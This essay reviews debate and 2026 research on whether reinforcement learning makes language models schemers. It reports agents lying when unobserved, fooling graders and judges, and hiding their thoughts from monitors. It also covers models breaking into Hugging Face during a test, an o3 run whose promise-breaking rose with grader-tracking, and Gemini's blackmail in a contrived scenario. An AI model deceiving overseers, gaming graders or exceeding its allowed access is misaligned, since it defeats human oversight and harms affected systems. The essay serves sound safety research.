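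Byrnes based the third chart partly on theory and partly on heavy users' reports that the newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. A commenter replied that Anthropic had noticed the cheating in Claude 3.7 and that Claude 4 did it much less. Byrnes answered that he was worried about schemers, and that developers should be able to fix obvious cheating by ordinary means. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens his evidence, because if visible cheating and feigned niceness are separate problems, complaints about cheating do little to show that feigned niceness is growing.

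### From "don't lie" to "don't get caught lying"

The theoretical part of the argument concerns behaviorist rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour and its results. If a developer tries to make an agent honest by penalising the lies that somebody detects, undetected lies bring no penalty and may bring extra reward.

Suppose a truthful report earns 1 point, an undetected lie earns 2, and a detected lie loses 5. If the chance of detection is p, lying earns 2(1 − p) − 5p = 2 − 7p on average, which is more than 1 whenever p is below 1/7. A heavier penalty would lower this threshold, but not to zero. An agent that never knows when people are checking will learn to be honest if they check often enough. But an agent that can tell will score highest by lying only when no one is checking.

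Byrnes says consequentialist algorithms distort other harmless-sounding goals in the same way. Given the goal "It's good if the human is happy", the algorithm searches for whatever makes happiness most probable, and one option is to drug the human by force. He says people who built RL agents in the 2010s knew from experience that their agents were ruthless whenever they worked.

Developers could instead use a network trained to recognise good behaviour, as they do in RLHF. Byrnes thinks this works in RLHF because the training is gentle, often with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained network. If developers train an LLM much harder this way, it produces nonsense that the judging network scores highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. A brain-like AGI would need strong training because reward has to build all of its behaviour from scratch, and Byrnes expects a capable planner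 to find dangerous ways of getting high scores rather than silly ones.

One commenter argued that honesty may be easier than faking, because people are good at reading each other and keeping up two stories takes effort. Byrnes thinks keeping up two stories is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss the plot of a television series and then its actors. He suspects that most people find lying emotionally tiring because they are not sociopaths. He also doesn't expect tools that read an AI's thoughts to help much. If they worked, developers would find scheming, but training again in the same way would produce it again, and training against the tools' findings would teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

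In the same exchange, Byrnes said that reward would at best be neutral between an honest agent and a careful schemer, and would more likely favour the schemer. Pretraining gives an LLM an honest starting point, and neutral reward would not push it away from honesty. Reward would override that honesty only if it favoured the schemer, for example because enough lies earned reward without being detected. Byrnes's argument is stronger for a brain-like AGI, which has no honest starting point.

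### Two routes to superintelligence

Byrnes concludes that ASI will be ruthless by default, whether or not it comes from LLMs. He expects LLMs to keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case he thinks they will never get far beyond what humans have written, and somebody will eventually build ASI another way. If LLMs do get far beyond human writing, he thinks it will be because somebody has made them consequentialist. He also thinks that human-level LLMs would probably invent the more dangerous kind of AI themselves, unless they were much wiser and better at cooperating than people are.

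The two routes may overlap. Greenblatt replied to *Foom & Doom 2* that if planning agents like MuZero return to prominence, developers will probably use LLMs as components in them. He also expects RLHF and methods of monitoring AI to carry over to these agents. Such a hybrid might keep some human habits, though Byrnes could still ask which component makes the decisions.

To show why he thinks imitation runs out, Byrnes imagines millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new data from outside. Humanity was once in a similar position. Nobody handed Stone Age people a textbook, yet their descendants invented writing, mathematics and a global economy with much the same brains. For the LLMs to do likewise:

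1. They would have to store their discoveries somewhere. Byrnes doubts that notes could hold whole new sciences in a usable form, so the discoveries would have to go into the weights.
2. Something would have to decide which ideas to keep. No human text covers the new sciences, so imitation cannot decide.
3. If the LLMs kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. Byrnes thinks they would have to keep whatever worked, by the standard of some objective.
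4. Each round would then move the weights further towards that objective and away from human text.

If each century added as much training material as the original pretraining, human text would make up one eleventh of the total after ten centuries. But a network's early training can affect what it learns later, so human text could still have a large influence.

### Could human restraint survive?

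In the debate under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a commenter argued that the box shows only that LLMs are poor imitators. A perfect imitation of humanity, the commenter said, would invent writing, since humanity did, and would do so with human goals and restraint. Byrnes replied that LLMs can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to work out a subject that nobody has yet invented. This claim about what LLMs can learn doesn't show that learning like Joe would make them ruthless. Byrnes accepts that people are consequentialists too and that most of them are not sociopaths, which he credits to their social drives. If LLMs have absorbed something that works like those drives, as the commenter thought, it could restrain them in the same way.

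Another commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep LLMs nice by continuing character training while the models learned. In character training, a developer gives the model a written description of good character and trains it on the answers it produces while following that description. The commenter added that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values.

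Byrnes answered that character training works only because the model has learned from human text. A model that has just written "I will be honest" tends to be honest next, because people who write such things usually are. If everybody on the internet lied immediately after promising honesty, the same training would produce a liar. So the further the weights drift from pretraining, the less reason we have to expect character training to work. Developers could instead have an unchanging copy of the model judge the answers, but he thinks strong training would teach the learner to fool the judge, and weak training would eventually fail to correct its drift.

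His answer applies best to a model that has already drifted a long way, but the proposal was to correct the model continually, while it still uses the word "honest" as people do. The proposal would fail if each round of learning did more damage than the next round of character training could repair, and neither side estimated whether that would happen.

When asked what would change his mind, Byrnes named three results that would confuse him, though he said this was weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only RLVR from random weights, and got an AI that was not a psychopath. He would probably be confused if RLVR had made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language and the model still wasn't a psychopath. He might be confused if a model had results that its pretrained version had only a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing.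 The second result comes closest to testing whether reward overrides human dispositions, since the model in the first has no pretraining and therefore no such dispositions to lose.

### Less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

Byrnes says he is more hopeful about solving the technical problem than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which shaped people's innate drives, and those drives then shape what each person wants. Byrnes thinks programmers will choose an AGI's drives directly by writing its reward function, which removes one step where things can go wrong.

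He also thinks an ASI could have mixed preferences, caring about more than the distant future. An AI that only wants its owner to end up powerful might lock her away, seize power and hand it over later. An AI that wants her to stay in control throughout should accept her corrections. He says an AI with such preferences could also hand power to people or an institution, so its makers would not have to specify a perfect future in advance.

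A commenter objected that some restraints would not last, because an AI that merely dislikes committing murder itself might build a successor that doesn't mind. Byrnes replied that a wish for the owner to stay in control is about the state of the world, so the AI would want its successors to share it. The commenter also denied that Yudkowsky expects AIs to care only about the distant future, and Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 2* saying that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

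Byrnes is still pessimistic about the outcome. When Shapira pressed him for his probability of "doom", he picked 90%, with caveats about what such a number means. Most of his extra pessimism comes from the new kind of AI he expects, not LLMs. He said he struggles to imagine things going well, but that this is partly a fact about him and not just about the world.

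## As reinforcement learning grows, do language models stay human-like and within human knowledge?

Byrnes expects that LLMs will never get far beyond what people have written and that heavy RL will displace their human-like dispositions. Either prediction could fail without the other. An LLM might prove theorems that nobody had been able to prove and still turn ruthless, or it might stay kind without ever having an original idea.

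### Can an LLM learn a new subject from its own notes?

Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) that an LLM can't imitate the way a person changes over a month of study. An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so it can only hold new material in its context window, the text it reads before producing each next word. To imitate a student, it would have to work out where all the changes in her brain lead without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out is to run the learning algorithm and make the changes, and a system that does this is itself learning rather than imitating a learner.

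Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose developers train an LLM on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing derived from it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He strongly predicts that the LLM would fail. Almost every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar idea to another, so a newcomer can't understand it. A student comes to understand it over weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads.

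An LLM starts afresh with each word, passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Some ideas can only be understood after others. For example, people have to understand how to multiply by a matrix before they can understand an eigenvector, which is roughly a direction that a matrix stretches without turning. If a chain of new ideas is too long for the stack, the model has to output a word before it reaches the end of the chain.

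A commenter objected that LLMs can write notes for themselves. Each word the model writes becomes input to its lowest layers, which can then use a conclusion that the top layer reached, and the chain can grow as long as necessary. RL could reward notes that help, and a model might learn to write analogies suited to its own early layers and to try another explanation when the first one isn't working. Byrnes replied that such notes are equivalent to extra textbook pages. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors to the model in a single pass, he doesn't see how adding pages in the model's own words would explain them.

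Byrnes and the commenter may partly have had different skills in mind. To check that (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a model can write down 2×1 + 1×1 = 3, then 1×1 + 2×1 = 3, and notice that (3, 3) is three times (1, 1). Each step needs only arithmetic, so notes get around the limit on layers. Byrnes accepts that an LLM could in principle compute anything in this mechanical way, but he doesn't think it would understand enough to extend the subject. The exchange slightly favored Byrnes, but only on argument, because nobody had run his experiment. The commenter agreed that current models would fail it and ended up slightly less sure that good enough notes exist.

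The commenter's other objection, which may matter more for safety, is that AI research already has well-developed concepts, so LLMs might automate it without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

Byrnes expects that repeatedly training an LLM on its own conclusions would fail. If a program did this successfully, he would call it continual learning, but he would credit the program rather than imitation.

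### What does RLVR add?

If RLVR teaches LLMs things that pretraining did not, they may be able to exceed the limits of imitation. In a 2025 study that Byrnes relies on, Yue and colleagues let models attempt each problem many times, and with enough attempts the versions without RLVR caught up with those that had it. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly fail on its first try, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999^1000). The study's result supports Byrnes's view because it suggests that RLVR mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

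Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA came to a different conclusion in their ProRL paper, writing that RL can find solutions "entirely absent in base models" if it runs long enough on novel tasks. Byrnes answered them in the comments under his July 2026 post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the pretrained model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will solve the whole problem once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never. If RLVR raises the figure for each step to 95%, the model will succeed about 36% of the time (0.95^20), even though the pretrained model could already take every step.

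He is right that such a result doesn't have to involve a new kind of reasoning. But going from never succeeding to succeeding a third of the time is a large gain, and many human discoveries are also long chains of familiar steps. Byrnes said he had only skimmed the NVIDIA paper, and he had warned that some of his own evidence was old by RLVR standards. These studies don't settle how much RLVR adds to the strongest models of late 2026.

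Another commenter asked why companies would spend perhaps 20% of their training compute on RL if it conveys so little information. Byrnes replied that RLVR changes the model only slightly but makes it much better at the things companies care about. Companies would gladly make the same change by imitation, which needs far less compute, but that requires an existing model to imitate.

Byrnes's better evidence is that people can still mostly read what LLMs write while they reason. A teenager in her first number theory course would not understand the notes she would later write as a professional mathematician, because years of study would have changed how she thinks. Byrnes infers that RLVR has changed LLMs much less than that. A commenter objected that mathematicians also have ideas they can't put into words and still write legible notes. Byrnes agreed that the reasoning could stay readable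 if RLVR added some new ways of thinking, but not if it transformed the model completely.

This evidence may not last. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examined why reasoning models increasingly write odd, seemingly nonsensical language. In his experiments, the drift appeared when RLVR trained a model on novel tasks, where developers could not have elicited the desired behaviour from the pretrained model. He also proved that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the model's expected reward. The experiments support Byrnes's use of readable reasoning as a gauge of how far RLVR has gone. They also count against the idea that RLVR only sharpens behaviour already present in the pretrained model.

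If Koller is right, developers who push RLVR further may produce a model whose written reasoning nobody can recognise, and so end up running one of the tests Byrnes proposed in February.

### Open problems, new concepts and lasting knowledge

In March, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. By autumn, AI was settling central problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The result implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension.

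In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). An exponent of 9/4 means that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Decades of human work had lowered the upper bound on the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

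These proofs are strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he distinguishes solving a problem from inventing the concepts that a whole field then uses. In July he discussed earlier AI results, mainly one on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. He said mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the solution using ideas they already had. He compared this to learning a man's name, and contrasted it with the 200 years in which mathematicians went from having no number theory to the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that connect number theory with other fields.

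RL can sometimes build new knowledge on a large scale. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in a 72-hour training run. A commenter replied that Go has properties many other fields lack, so nobody should have expected the same from RLVR. Byrnes thought this strengthened his point, since pretraining does give LLMs a huge body of connected knowledge.

His claim about concepts holds if mathematicians can absorb the autumn proofs as easily as he says they absorbed the earlier one, but not if the proofs contain ideas that mathematicians have to learn from scratch and then find useful elsewhere. The 9/4 result is surprising, but that doesn't settle the question, because a surprising answer can still rest on familiar ideas.

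Neither proof shows an LLM accumulating discoveries in its own weights. In the spring, Byrnes had discounted another AI system for mathematics because it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. That objection is weaker for local smoothing, since OpenAI's models had the proof a day before it was in Lean, though their training may have relied heavily on automated checks. A company can also include this year's proofs in the training text for next year's model. Knowledge would then build up, perhaps quickly, though not in the sealed box of LLMs that Byrnes imagined.

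So the mathematics supports his critics on how useful LLMs can be at the frontier of knowledge, but supports neither side on whether they could develop a new science alone. In July, Byrnes still thought that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". He admitted that he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. He is confident that LLMs will not invent technology centuries beyond our imagination and colonise the galaxy, but that is compatible with almost anything they might do in the next few years.

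Byrnes's main view did not change over the autumn. In *My AGI safety research*, his annual review published on 4 December, ten days after the 9/4 proof, Byrnes (2026) copied his account of the danger from the previous year with minor updates. He still describes the brain's main learning algorithm as different from LLMs and more powerful.

### What kind of misbehaviour does each reward produce?

In July, a commenter said that nobody had a reasonable bound on how quickly RL dilutes an LLM's niceness. Byrnes replied that he couldn't derive one from first principles, but that some data now existed.

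He gave his own reading of it in August, in *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment*. Imitation produces human vices, such as the jealousy and spite of the early Bing chatbot. Training on human approval produces flattery. RLVR produces a "literal genie", which satisfies the automatic check by any available means. When another LLM acts as judge, the model learns to trick it, especially on tasks complicated enough to confuse it. As a rule of thumb, the more developers use one kind of training, the more of its characteristic misbehaviour they get. Developers now mix several kinds, so he expects a model to infer which grader is in use and behave accordingly.

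Byrnes's example of the literal genie is a group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The independent evaluator METR investigated in August and thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic assessed four break-ins by its own models and found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly but had not tried to conceal it. The recklessness fits Byrnes's account of RLVR. The lack of concealment does not support his fear of schemers, though a successful schemer would be hard to find.

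Byrnes's four categories are a way to sort incidents after they happen, and most incidents would fit one of them. Testing requires measuring how a model changes throughout training.

### Does RL make a model care about its grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies scheming, ran such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or whatever it thinks will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two behaviors look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

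The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the leadership, the model cares about its developers' wishes. If both follow the grader, it is what they call reward-seeking. They checked the method on models trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

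They then applied it to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, at different points in an RL run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Point in o3's RL run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
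| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Early in the run, the change of belief roughly doubled the odds that the model would break its promise, and late in the run it multiplied them by about 68. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over other parties, while its choices between the other parties changed little. In a separate experiment, they compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the cheating one.

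This is the best evidence so far for the override claim, because it shows a disposition changing, as RL continues, in the direction Byrnes predicted. RL clearly made the model more sensitive to the grader. But the study does not show an honest model becoming dishonest. Before reading any of the invented documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, and the early version broke it far more often than the table suggests. The study also leaves open how far safety training would have prevented this change.

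A reward-seeker is not necessarily a schemer either. It may seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and the method doesn't show which. In the first case, developers could steer it fairly well by rewarding the right things, as the 9% suggests. They would lose that control wherever nobody was grading or the grader made mistakes.

o3 is also an old model by now, but Højmark and colleagues point to Anthropic's findings on the much newer Claude Fable 5. Internally, it distinguished training tasks that were easy to cheat on from other tasks, and it did so more as training went on. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So some tracking of graders persists in newer models, though these findings don't show how often that tracking leads to bad behaviour.

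In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. This favours Byrnes's critics, since it suggests that RLVR does not always make models reward-seeking. But it was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo 3 may have had much less RL than o3. If the effect appears only above a certain amount of RL, that would also fit Byrnes's rule of thumb that more RL brings more of its characteristic misbehaviour.

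### Which traits survive later training?

Developers often follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates chosen examples, many of them written by an older "teacher" model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies traits that Google's Gemini showed after this stage, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a highly contrived scenario. Deleting the examples that showed a trait was often surprisingly ineffective at removing it. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the same prompts did not.

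The result supports Byrnes's view that imitation still shapes much of an LLM's character. It also gives some hope that good traits can last, since inherited good traits may be as hard to remove as bad ones. But inheritance could equally preserve damage done by reward. Byrnes pointed out in a comment on *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* that a model trained to imitate a literal genie can become one without any RL of its own. The Gemini study did not test whether inherited kindness survives heavy RLVR.

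Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December, offers a way to measure this kind of change. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for calculating which pressures in RL make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related calculation based on the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E(w·Δs)

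Here T is the average level of a trait, s is how strongly an answer shows it, and w is the factor by which a training update multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance measures selection, which is how much the update favours answers that show the trait. The last term, transmission, measures changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait, which can occur if researchers use the network's internal activity to measure the trait.

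Suppose 80% of a model's answers are honest, and an update makes honest answers 0.95 times as likely and dishonest ones 1.2 times as likely. The covariance between honesty and these multipliers is 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.8 = −0.04, so honesty falls to 76%. If the update had treated both kinds of answer equally, the covariance would have been zero and honesty would have stayed at 80%. A trait can therefore decline even if nobody penalises it, because it is less common in the answers that earn reward. One experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* varies how often training hints are correct, then tracks how easily a wrong hint sways the model's answers.

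The framework can describe a trait that erodes, persists or grows, so it favours neither side. It lets researchers calculate how fast a trait would change instead of guessing. In the example, if each further update favoured dishonest answers over honest ones by the same ratio, honesty would fall from 80% to about 28% after ten updates. Researchers could measure this pressure and the opposing pressure of character training in the same model, which would supply the estimate missing from the February debate.
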